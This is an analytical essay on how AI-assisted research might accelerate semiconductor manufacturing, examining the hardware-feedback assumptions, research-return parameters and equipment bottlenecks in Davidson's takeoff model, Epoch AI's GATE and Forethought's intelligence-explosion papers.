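# How fast AI could speed up chip manufacturing: the assumptions in models of AI takeoff and compute growth

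## Chip manufacturing and the models that let AI speed it up

Semiconductor manufacturing is the production of computer chips on discs of silicon, in factories that cost billions of dollars and take years to build. AI companies train and run their systems on thousands of specialised chips at a time, so the supply and quality of these chips limit how much AI anyone can build or use.

Some researchers who forecast AI progress therefore include a hardware feedback loop in their models. AI helps companies make better or cheaper chips, the chips run more AI, and the extra AI does more of the work of improving chips. The speed of the loop depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about factories. AI might quickly suggest a new recipe for etching silicon, but somebody still has to run it on a machine and wait for the result.

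### From process research to volume production

Few companies both design and fabricate chips, because the two require such different skills, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm design chips and leave the fabrication to foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The dominant foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which in 2024 did over 60 percent of the world's contract chip manufacturing and 90 percent of its advanced chip manufacturing. Foundries buy their machines, which the industry calls tools, from specialist toolmakers. The best known is ASML, a Dutch company that builds the extreme ultraviolet scanners that foundries use to print the finest patterns.

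A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. In advanced fabs, a wafer is 30 centimetres across and has room for dozens of large AI processors or hundreds of phone chips. An advanced chip needs many hundreds of process steps, which include laying down a film of material, projecting a pattern onto it with light, etching away part of the film, and cleaning or measuring the wafer. The wafer returns to the same types of tool many times as the circuit grows layer by layer. The time from the first step to the last, including the hours a wafer spends queueing for busy tools, is called the cycle time. Cycle time affects research as well as output, because an engineer who changes an early step may have to wait until the wafer is finished to see how the change affects a working circuit.

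A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Node names once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip, so a 130-nanometre chip had features 130 nanometres wide. Foundries later raised density by building transistors upward, but kept giving new nodes smaller numbers as labels. TSMC's current leading node is N2, its "2-nanometre" process, and A14, its "1.4-nanometre" process, comes next. A14 should deliver 50 percent more energy efficiency and 23 percent more logic density than N2P, an improved version of N2, according to TSMC figures in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026).

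A14 is also a convenient example of how a node moves from the laboratory to the market. In process research, engineers chose its transistor structure, materials and order of steps. A process then moves to a pilot line, a small production line where engineers run test wafers, work out why circuits fail and change the recipe. Meanwhile the foundry prepares a process design kit, the rules and models that chip designers use to work out what the process can build. Version 0.9 of the A14 kit, a stage the industry treats as good enough for real design work, was ready by late 2026. TSMC expects to start risk production, which is trial manufacture before the process is fully proven, in the second half of 2027.

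The yield ramp comes next. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It starts low on a new process and rises as engineers find and remove the sources of defects. A14 should then reach volume production in the second half of 2028, though yield keeps improving after that point.

TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said at the company's results meeting in July 2026 that developing a node like A14, building the capacity for it and ramping it to large-scale production now takes five to seven years. Wei has also said that customers take two to three years to design a complex chip on a new process, and another one or two to qualify the chip and ramp it. The customers' years overlap with the foundry's, so the two can't simply be added together. The source for the customer figures, 3DTested's *TSMC very nervous about AI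 bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*, looks like a repost of another outlet's report, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

TSMC's teams work on several nodes at once, so the company does not have to wait five to seven years between them. It plans volume production of A14 in 2028 and of two further nodes, A13 and A12, in 2029. A breakthrough in AI-assisted process research in 2027 would come too late to change much about A14, because customers are already using its design rules. It would mainly affect nodes that reach volume production later.

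### Computation per dollar

Modellers usually reduce all of this to one number, computation per dollar (FLOP/$), which is how many arithmetic operations a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives an example. An Nvidia H100 processor costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10^22 per year, so a dollar buys about 10^18 operations per year. Large installations get fewer operations per dollar because they also need cooling, power equipment and fast connections between processors.

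Computation per dollar is a convenient measure, but it reflects more than manufacturing. It rises when a foundry packs more transistors onto a wafer, and also when Nvidia does the same arithmetic with fewer transistors or cuts its prices. Stanford's reviewers report that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in line with past trends around 2012. Their chart comes from a 2019 talk by Qualcomm's Steve Mollenkopf and ends around 2016, so it doesn't show what has happened on recent nodes. If the flattening has continued, design must account for a good part of the later gains, and a model fitted to past computation per dollar will count improvements that did not come from manufacturing as returns to hardware research.

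### Four things AI might change

To see what AI could do for manufacturing in particular, it helps to write out what a year's output consists of:

computing power shipped = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × computing power per chip

AI might improve the manufacturing process so that more chips fit on a wafer or each chip has more computing power. A14's 23 percent gain in logic density over N2 is this kind of improvement, but it's modest. It comes roughly three years after N2 entered volume production, so it amounts to about 7 percent a year.

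Development time determines how often the process terms in the formula change, though it is not itself a term. If AI halved the interval between nodes and each node still brought the same improvement, the yearly gain from density would roughly double. A foundry could instead keep its schedule and use AI's help to aim for a better node.

Yield does appear, with a ceiling. A fab that already gets 70 percent working chips can gain at most a factor of 1.43 from perfect yield, however clever its engineers or their software become. The gain is largest early in a node's life, when yield is low. (The formula that links yield to defects comes later.)

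The number of wafers has no such ceiling, but it grows only as companies add fabs and tools or get more wafers out of the ones they have. N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TSMC says N2's yield has improved faster than that of the 3-nanometre node before it, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). TSMC still needed more factories, and was bringing five 2-nanometre fabs into their production ramp in 2026 alone. It expects the capacity of the 2-nanometre family to more than double again in 2027, according to UDN's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點*, and it is also trying to get more wafers out of each line.

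A claim that AI will "speed up chip manufacturing" by some factor is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity speeds up. This factor, the manufacturing-side acceleration, compares the industry with AI to the same industry without it, and it can differ for each quantity. If an AI tool cuts a node's development from six years to three, the acceleration is two for development and one (no speedup) for the number of fabs TSMC can build. A model can assume a speedup in one quantity and none in the others, sometimes without its users noticing, because a single figure for hardware progress can combine them all.

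### The models

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to 100 percent. His June 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives a median of about three years. The model calculates the effective computing power of the largest AI training run by multiplying the quality of AI software, computation per dollar, and the dollars spent on chips. As AI improves in the model, it takes over a growing share of both software and hardware research.

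GATE, a broader model that the research institute Epoch AI released in March 2025, lets economists and policymakers simulate how AI automation would affect output, investment and growth under assumptions they choose. In the model, a planner divides the economy's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. Money is the only input to hardware research, so AI improves chips indirectly. Automation makes the economy richer and investment in AI more worthwhile, so the planner spends more on research.

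The research organisation Forethought published two companion papers in March 2025 on how AI could drive its own improvement. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes one feedback loop in software from two in hardware and discusses how long each would take to complete a cycle. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) examines whether each loop would speed up over time, which depends on r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Neither paper contains a full simulation, and the second is labelled a rough research note.

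The newest model is in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from April 2026. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy's research sectors as a network, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, to find the exact condition under which growth keeps accelerating. It distinguishes a technological feedback loop, in which better technology directly helps further research, from an economic one, in which higher output funds that research. The same distinction helps in comparing the older models. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI affects chips through both loops, while in GATE it does so through the economic one, via the budget.

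The two simulations also treat manufacturing differently once the research is done. Davidson includes a delay between hardware research and the production of state-of-the-art chips, because companies sometimes have to upgrade fabs or build new ones. He models the quantity of chips through spending, and he based his guess for spending growth partly on how long it takes to build a fab. In GATE's equations, a gain in hardware efficiency immediately applies to all newly bought chips. GATE represents supply limits as an adjustment cost, so the faster the planner tries to expand the stock of computing power, the more each addition costs. Neither model has a separate variable for yield, which can only contribute as part of computation per dollar.

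GATE does capture the fact that better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. Suppose the world owns 100 units of computing power, loses 30 of them in a year to wear and obsolescence (the 30 percent rate comes from the GATE paper), and buys 40 new units. It ends the year with 110. If chips had become twice as good per dollar, the same spending would buy 80 units and the total would be 150. If software had become twice as good instead, the 110 units would do the work of 220. The more slowly factories replace the old stock, the longer a better chip takes to have much effect.

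### Where manufacturing falls in Forethought's two hardware loops

Forethought describes two hardware loops. The chip technology loop covers AI improving the quality of chips. In its central case, AI automates all the cognitive research and development at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies, with no increase in the number of factories. The chip production loop covers AI increasing the quantity of chips. In its central case, robots do all the work of building and running fabs, including mining and transporting the raw materials.

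Forethought distinguishes chip technology from chip production by separating thinking from physical work, rather than chip design from foundry work. A TSMC engineer who plans a new etching process and an ASML engineer who designs a better scanner both work on chip technology, while the person who installs the scanner works on chip production. Manufacturing therefore lies in both loops. Davidson and colleagues call software and chip technology, as they define it, virtual, and so conclude that better AI leads straightforwardly to better chip technology. On their account, only chip production needs the further step of robots and other machines.

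The word "virtual" is hard to square with a pilot line, where process research consists largely of running wafers through tools. Forethought itself expects chip technology to be automated after software partly because hardware experiments must happen in the physical world. One can defend the definition as describing which labour AI replaces, since the planning and analysis are cognitive even if the experiments aren't. But progress won't necessarily keep pace with the cognitive work, and much of the disagreement about how fast this loop could run is about how far it would lag behind.

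Forethought's delays for the loops raise a similar question. In the chip technology loop, fabs take months to integrate a new technique and many months to print a stock of new chips, while the chip production loop is delayed by the years it takes to build new fabs. The shorter delay suits a new Nvidia design on an existing process, which a foundry can often start printing straight away, but it fits a new node badly. TSMC's schedule for A14 leaves about a year between risk production and mass production, and Wei's five to seven years include both the research and the building of capacity. Forethought allows that some parts of the chip technology loop, such as ASML's work on new scanners, move more slowly than chip design, and expects AI to shorten the delays as it improves.

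Raising yield has features of both chip technology and chip production. Finding the cause of a defect is cognitive work, as in chip technology, but the result is more working chips of the same quality, as in chip production. Raising yield requires no new factory, so if AI turned out to be good at it, the gain would arrive sooner than a new fab could. A model that attributes all growth in the number of chips to robots and construction would miss this gain.

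## How much hardware improvement the models expect from more research

How fast the chip technology loop runs depends first on how much chips improve when more research goes into them. The models describe this with r, the number of doublings in output for each doubling of cumulative research, which for chips means:

computation per dollar ∝ (cumulative research input)^r

The research input is cumulative because each generation of chips builds on all the work before it. If the industry doubled its research staff, chips would not immediately improve, but the research total would start to grow twice as fast.

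A feedback loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each year is proportional to computation per dollar. Once cumulative research has doubled, AI has to do twice as much research each year to keep the total growing at the same percentage rate. If r is above 1, computation per dollar has more than doubled by then, so AI does more research than that and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, computation per dollar has less than doubled, so the next doubling takes longer.

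### Where the figure of 5.2 comes from

The models take r from Tom Davidson. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his 2023 study, he measured research input as inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research, including research on equipment. He calculated r by dividing the growth rate of computation per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending.

| Period | r | Growth of computation per dollar, per year | Growth of cumulative research spending, per year |
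|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

These rates compound continuously, so 28 percent a year means a doubling every two and a half years. Davidson takes his central estimate from the row for GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that run most AI. He thinks r could be higher if the industry returned to its long-run record, or lower if returns have worsened since 2018.

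Because r is an exponent, the range from 4.3 to 7.1 implies very different rates of hardware improvement. One doubling of cumulative research would multiply computation per dollar by 20 if r is 4.3, by 37 if r is 5.2, and by 137 if r is 7.1.

The table's four rows also rest on less data than they appear to. The first three use price data only for 1970, 2008 and 2018. The last two use the same growth of spending, so the difference between 4.3 and 5.2 comes entirely from the choice of price series. Other price series differ by more than that. Epoch AI's study of GPU prices, which supplied Davidson's last row, also lists an estimate from the earlier literature that computation per dollar doubles only every 4.4 years, which would put r at about 2.9.

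The estimate depends just as much on whose research spending is counted. Nvidia's research budget grew 14 percent a year from 2005 to 2021, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, and dividing GPU progress by that rate gives an r of only 2. That measure is too narrow, since Nvidia's chips also depend on research at the toolmakers and at TSMC, whose research spending has grown by only 4 to 5 percent a year. Davidson expects a narrow measure to be more relevant over a few years, when companies can adapt existing processes to AI, and a broad one over decades, when they need new kinds of hardware.

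### Moore's law and the rising cost of ideas

Davidson took his spending data from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. The paper is famous for what sounds like the opposite result, an estimate that keeping up Moore's law (the doubling of chip density about every two years) had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

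The two results are compatible. If r is 5.2, each doubling of computation per dollar takes about 14 percent more research than the one before. Over the roughly 21 doublings that Moore's law produced between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the research needed per doubling would grow by a factor of about 16. Since both calculations use the same spending data, their agreement isn't independent support for 5.2. But the finding by Bloom et al. isn't by itself an argument against the models, because an r of 5.2 already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

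### GATE's lower return on spending

Davidson's formula has one exponent, while the hardware equation in *GATE* has two:

growth rate of computation per dollar = θ × (computation per dollar)^(−φ) × (annual research spending)^λ

The exponent λ sets how much faster chips improve when companies spend more in a given year. It is usually below 1 because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent φ sets how much harder further progress becomes as chips improve. The constant θ makes the simulation start at the recent rate of progress, 27.5 percent a year. If spending grows steadily, computation per dollar eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as spending, so λ/φ plays the same role as r.

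Epoch's team started with a λ of 0.4, an estimate for human labour on the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. They divided this by Davidson's 5.2 to get a φ of 0.0769. They then multiplied λ by 0.35 to get 0.14, because extra money does not turn one for one into extra research labour. They did not change φ to match, so the default return is 0.14/0.0769, or about 1.8.

This looks like an error, or at least a more pessimistic assumption than the source supports. Davidson measured research in dollars, so his figure of 5.2 already accounts for spending that doesn't buy labour. Keeping the return on spending at 5.2 would have required lowering φ to about 0.027 as well as lowering λ.

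The figure of 1.8 also may not apply well to automated research. The 0.35 discount concerns human labour, where a bigger budget presumably goes partly into higher pay for scarce experts. A company that used AI researchers could get more of them by buying more chips. The discount should therefore shrink as AI took over the work, and without it GATE's return would be 5.2. The default λ stays at 0.14 however much research AI has automated, so it probably understates what a mostly automated industry would get for its money, assuming that an exponent taken from a chess program applies to chips.

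### Forethought's adjustments

Davidson and colleagues round the same estimate to 5, then adjust it for the case where only cognitive labour grows. They assume that human cognitive labour makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, so doubling it alone counts as 0.6 of a doubling of all inputs, and r falls to 3. This assumes that research labour can partly replace wafers and tools, which the next section examines.

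The Forethought researchers then double r to 6, because better chips also make it possible to train better models. Davidson had estimated that doubling the size of a training run at least doubles the useful work a model does per operation. So if chips become twice as good, the same budget runs twice as many operations, and each one does twice as much useful work. The 6 is therefore the return in AI research capacity, while the return for chips themselves is still 3. Finally, the researchers lower r to 4 because the easy improvements run out, a reduction they base on judgement rather than calculation. They mention a further reduction for physical limits but give no number.

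Together the adjustments multiply the starting value by 0.8, so r is above 1 for any starting value above 1.25. Even GATE's starting value of 1.8 gives an r of about 1.4. Whether the loop accelerates therefore doesn't depend much on Davidson's exact fit, though its speed does. The doubling for better models matters more. Without it, a starting value of 5 gives an r of 2, and 1.8 gives 0.7. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the chip technology loop accelerates on its own at only about 65 percent, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. That is fairly cautious for an r of 4, which suggests they have limited confidence in the calculation.

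### A tenfold rise in research

Suppose r = 5, all chip research to date adds up to 100 units, and the industry adds 5 units a year. Cumulative research then grows 5 percent a year, and computation per dollar grows 25 percent. If AI suddenly raises research to 50 units a year, cumulative research grows 50 percent a year and computation per dollar grows 250 percent, doubling every 3.3 months.

That pace slows if research stays at 50 units a year, because the total is 150 after the first year and another 50 units add only 33 percent. Computation per dollar would still be 7.6 times higher after one year and 32 times higher after two, compared with about 1.3 and 1.6 times without AI.

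The Full Takeoff Model would not produce these numbers, because it includes the stepping-on-toes effect, lowers r as chips approach physical limits, and adds a delay before factories make the better chips. Davidson also expects human research spending to rise much more slowly. He guesses that it could grow 17 percent a year once governments and companies recognize AI's value, which would eventually double computation per dollar every nine months. Because cumulative spending would speed up only gradually, he expects it to take more than ten years to reach that pace.

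The stepping-on-toes effect alone makes an enormous difference. In GATE's equation a tenfold rise in annual research speeds up progress by 10^λ:

| Response to ten times as much research a year | Immediate speedup | Growth of computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5 with no penalty | 10 | 250% a year | 3.3 months |
| GATE with λ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 69% a year | 12 months |
| GATE's default, λ = 0.14 | 1.4 | 38% a year | 22 months |

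We can't tell which row is right from the 2006 to 2022 data. Cumulative research grew smoothly at about 5 percent a year, so any λ fits the record equally well, provided φ is λ/5.2. A λ of 1 with a φ of 0.19 fits as well as a λ of 0.4 with a φ of 0.077, but the first implies a tenfold speedup and the second a factor of 2.5. Telling them apart would require a period in which research spending jumped, and Davidson's table has no such period.

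The GPU data also cover only 16 years, during which cumulative research grew 5.4 percent a year, or 2.4-fold in total. The industry in the example would match that growth in under three years. In the longer record, from 1970 to 2018, cumulative research rose more than fortyfold, and Davidson estimated r at between 4.3 and 7.1 in each period he tried. That is reasonable evidence that large amounts of additional research would still improve hardware. It doesn't show that the industry could absorb the research if it came ten times faster, since the fortyfold rise took 48 years and cumulative research never averaged more than 8.5 percent growth a year over any of his periods.

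Davidson calls his estimates of the response to investment "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He chose this type of growth model because it broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws, which he says is different from being well confirmed.

### How much of the gain came from manufacturing

Davidson's r covers chip design and pricing as well as manufacturing, because computation per dollar reflects all three. Over the long run, manufacturing probably accounted for most of the growth in computation per dollar. Chip density that doubles every two years grows about 35 percent a year, while computation per dollar grew 53 percent a year from 1970 to 2018. The rest of the growth includes the effects of better designs, changes in price and faster clock speeds, which came partly from smaller transistors.

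Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* examined 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores, the small calculating units that work in parallel on a GPU, explained almost all the progress. This suggests that manufacturing contributed, but it's unclear how much. Smaller transistors leave room for more cores, but Nvidia can also add cores by making a larger chip, which costs more to produce. The study also measures performance per chip, while the models use performance per dollar.

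Shorter number formats are another source of gains. Calculating with numbers stored in 16 bits or fewer, instead of 32, needs less circuitry, so the same silicon can do more calculations, and neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.69 years in 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.44 years in 16-bit arithmetic, while memory improved more slowly. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives a slower trend for 16-bit arithmetic across machine learning hardware generally. He credits both manufacturing and AI-specific design, and treats number formats and tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once) as a further gain.

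Chip designers can lower numerical precision only a few more times, because they have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and in some cases 4. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit arithmetic for consistency, so a value of r fitted to its data would leave out most of the gains from lower precision. A value fitted to the best available format would include those gains, and a model using it would project similar gains into the future.

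Prices also change for reasons unrelated to technology. Epoch AI has calculated performance per dollar for the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, with a measure that multiplies speed by the number of bits, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for doing half-length arithmetic twice as fast. Nvidia's H100 offered 25 percent more performance per inflation-adjusted dollar at the end of that period than at the start, though the chip itself hadn't changed. Epoch assumes that its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation accounts for the rest of the gain. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, partly because Epoch prices it near what Google pays to have it made, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's large margin.

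The clearest recent case is Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100. In Epoch's data, the first Blackwell chip, the GB200, offered about 1.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in late 2025, and its successor, the GB300, offered 2.3 times. TSMC makes both generations on versions of the same 4-nanometre process, so almost none of the gain came from a new node. Nvidia put two large chips in one package, redesigned the circuits and set a price that passed much of the gain on to customers. Some of this counts as manufacturing progress, because joining two large chips in a package takes specialised production steps, but it isn't the kind that Moore's law describes.

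Density now adds less to hardware improvement than it used to. TSMC's next node, A14, should raise density by 7 percent a year, which implies an r of only about 1.4 if research across the industry grows 5 percent a year. The node's full contribution is probably somewhat larger, because its energy efficiency should improve by more than its density. These are company targets for a single node, so they don't establish a trend, but they make an r of 5 look high for manufacturing alone, even if it is about right for chips as a whole. To estimate what AI could do in a fab, a modeller would do better to start with a lower r and use a separate one for chip design.

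### The record since 2022

Chips sold after Davidson's data end give a rough test of the fit. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), and its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives the same rate. This is equivalent to a continuously compounded rate of about 40 percent, which can be compared with Davidson's table.

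Research spending is harder to track. I-Connect007's *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022) reports that the ten biggest-spending companies spent $52.6 billion in 2021, about 65 percent of the industry's total, which puts the total near $81 billion. According to TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024), Intel spent $16.0 billion in 2023, or 16 percent of the total, so the industry spent about $100 billion. Spending grew about 11 percent a year between 2021 and 2023, or around 5 percent after US inflation, which is roughly the pace Davidson expected before any rush of AI investment.

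If cumulative spending also grew about 5 percent a year, an r of 5.2 would mean 26 percent annual growth in computation per dollar. The observed growth of 40 percent implies an r of about 8, above the top of Davidson's range. The spending figures cover 2021 to 2023 and the chip data cover 2023 to 2025, though some delay between research and sales is to be expected.

The r of 8 is unreliable because the three years of data contain only one change of chip generation, and the result depends heavily on how much of that change falls inside the window. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The same method gives an r of a little over 1 for the first period and nearly 14 for the second, although nothing suggests that research spending changed so abruptly.

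The Epoch series also covers only AI chips, while the spending covers all semiconductors. If research on AI chips grew 19 percent a year, as Nvidia's research budget did from 2016 to 2021, the recent gains imply an r of about 2. The data since 2022 are therefore compatible with an r anywhere from about 2 to 8, depending on which research one credits for the chips. They do rule out a stall in AI hardware progress, which the figures to mid-2024 might have suggested.

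### The ceiling on chip technology

No value of r can hold forever, because physics limits how much computation a chip can do with a given amount of energy and material. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology can still improve by about six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. GATE's default is five orders of magnitude, from 10^18 operations per year per dollar to 10^23.

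Epoch's team derived GATE's ceiling from energy. They took an estimate of the highest efficiency conventional silicon chips could ever reach, 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, assumed electricity would fall to one cent per kilowatt-hour, and spread the result over ten years of use. But the efficiency estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the starting value of 10^18 comes from an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. With the team's own 16-bit estimate of 3 × 10^14, the ceiling drops to about 10^22, which is four orders of magnitude above today's chips instead of five. That difference is significant, though well within the error of two orders of magnitude in either direction that the team allows for.

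The ceiling affects GATE's results long before chips reach it. The growth rate is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude of improvement that remain, so the first tenfold improvement cuts the rate by a fifth if five orders of magnitude were available at the start, or by a quarter if four were.

Limits on the present type of transistor may be much closer. Epoch's GPU study forecast that performance per chip would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, assuming transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. That is about 1.5 to 15 times the performance of an H100, which already does about 7 × 10^13. Chips could still become cheaper or more efficient after that. The forum post *The pace of progress, 4 years later* notes that the industry's roadmap has moved its target of an 8-nanometre half-pitch (half the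 distance between neighbouring lines on a chip) from 2028 to 2033. The post leaves open whether shrinking has stalled or engineers keep finding easier ways to improve chips in the meantime.

If transistors stop shrinking, most of the improvement that Forethought describes as possible would have to come from new kinds of device, cheaper production or better design. Davidson fitted r to decades in which shrinking supplied much of the gain, so the fit is least reliable for the improvements that would remain. The models account for this only by making returns fall as chips approach the ceiling, and how steeply they fall matters a great deal. If r stayed at 5 throughout, sixteen times today's cumulative research would achieve all six orders of magnitude of improvement.

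## Whether AI research labour can stand in for wafers, tools and time

A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, but chip research also needs wafers, tools and time, which copying researchers doesn't provide. How quickly AI could supply sixteen times today's cumulative research, and so how fast the chip technology loop runs, depends on how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of the other three. The Full Takeoff Model calculates this with one equation, and the result depends largely on two numbers in it.

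### Automating part of the research

Davidson divides research into many tasks, each taking a share of the total effort. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives three task-based equations, for hardware research, software research and the production of goods and services. Each equation combines human labour, AI labour and capital (machines and equipment).

Suppose for the moment that research is all thinking, and that AI takes over half the tasks. The human researchers move to the other half and can spend twice as long on each task. If the AI systems merely keep up, every task gets twice as much work as before and research doubles. If the AI systems do far more than keep up, research rises further, though the human tasks hold it back. In general, when AI automates a share x of the tasks, research grows by a factor of between

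1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. At zero, extra work on the plentiful tasks always helps. The further ρ falls below zero, the sooner the scarce tasks become a bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which turns the second expression into 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies research by between 2 and 8.

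These factors describe the immediate jump after sudden automation. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the yearly rate of progress would later gradually fall.

Davidson then adds equipment. Machines do a fixed share of the tasks, which neither people nor AI can do. He sets this share at 30 percent for hardware research. The table shows how much difference it makes if the same ρ of −0.5 applies to equipment.

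| Share of cognitive tasks that AI does | Research multiplied by, with no equipment tasks | Research multiplied by, with equipment doing 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 to 2 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 to 8 | 1.6 to 3.3 |
| 75% | 4 to 64 | 2.4 to 6.7 |
| 90% | 10 to 1,000 | 3.7 to 9.6 |

Equipment hardly matters when AI does only a fifth of the thinking, but it matters a great deal near full automation, which is the case the chip technology loop describes.

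Davidson also estimates when AI would start to add more to the growth of research input than rising human effort does. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he supposes that the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better software, doubles every year or so. If AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks, and cognitive tasks make up 70 percent of the total, AI adds about 17 percent a year to research input. That matches the growth he expects in human research effort. This calculation sets ρ to zero, and he notes that bottlenecks would raise the threshold somewhat above a quarter.

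### The ceiling that equipment sets

If AI can do all the cognitive tasks, the equation simplifies to two inputs:

research = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the amount of equipment and L the amount of cognitive work, both measured relative to today, and α is the share of tasks that equipment does. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With unlimited AI researchers and today's equipment, only the equipment term remains, and research can't exceed α^(1/ρ) times its present rate.

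At a ρ of −0.5, the ceiling is one divided by the square of equipment's share of the tasks. If that share is 10 percent, the ceiling is 100. At 30 percent it is about 11, and at 40 percent it is about 6.

Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional capital would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise GDP only about 6-fold. He reasons that billions of brilliant, fast-thinking minds could probably speed up research a great deal, but couldn't do nearly as much to supply people with goods using today's technology.

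The published parameters don't produce the ceiling of 100. An equipment share of 30 percent gives 100 only if ρ is about −0.26. The stated −0.5 probably describes the bottleneck between tasks that AI does and tasks that people still do, with a value closer to zero for equipment in hardware research. The mismatch for GDP is smaller. Davidson assigns capital half the tasks in the wider economy, which gives a ceiling of 4 when ρ is −0.5. A footnote in his longer report gives 4, but the summary gives 6.

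Rebuilding the hardware equation from the 30 percent and the −0.5 therefore gives a ceiling one-ninth as high as the one Davidson intended.

### What supports the numbers

Davidson based the 30 percent share on how research spending is divided between labour and capital. He found that labour's share was about 65 percent, and perhaps as high as 90 percent, depending on how one classifies some of the costs. Equipment would then do between 10 and 35 percent of the tasks, which with a substitution parameter of −0.5 puts the ceiling anywhere from 100 down to 8. As he points out, the data cover research and development in general, not chips specifically.

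Process research probably uses more equipment than average. An extreme ultraviolet scanner costs roughly $200 million, or $40 million a year over five years, as much as 200 engineers at $200,000 each. A pilot line for an advanced node needs access to several scanners and hundreds of other tools, though a foundry can share some of them with its production lines.

The model has no separate category for physical work, so Davidson suggests counting it alongside equipment, among the tasks that capital does. For example, an AI system without a robot can't replace the worn parts of an etching chamber, so a technician has to. Process research needs many people who do this kind of work.

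Davidson and colleagues assume a 60 percent labour share without deriving it, which leaves 40 percent for everything else. That is more cautious than the 30 percent equipment share in the earlier model and seems a better fit for a pilot line, but we can't tell from the paper whether the true non-labour share is 40 percent or 60.

There is better evidence for ρ. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) measured the US stock of research equipment from 1968 to 2019 and estimated how equipment and research labour combine to produce patent applications. They found an elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent, of 0.7 to 0.8. An elasticity below 1 means that equipment and labour are complements, so research can't do without either. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to a ρ of zero,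 and the estimates put ρ in Davidson's equation between about −0.43 and −0.25.

| Equipment share | Ceiling at ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.43 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 215 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 11 | 17 | 123 |
| 40% | 6 | 8.5 | 39 |

Davidson's 100-fold guess falls inside this range, towards the top if equipment does 30 percent of the tasks, so the estimate by Growiec and colleagues gives his guess some support. But their estimate covers the whole American economy, where a patent might describe a drug, a machine or software. It also comes from a period in which the ratio of researchers to equipment changed gradually. Nobody has observed an industry with a thousand times as many researchers per tool, and the ceiling depends entirely on what happens at ratios like that. The ceiling is also sensitive to small differences in the estimate. If equipment does 30 percent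 of the tasks, an elasticity of 0.8 gives a ceiling seven times as high as an elasticity of 0.7.

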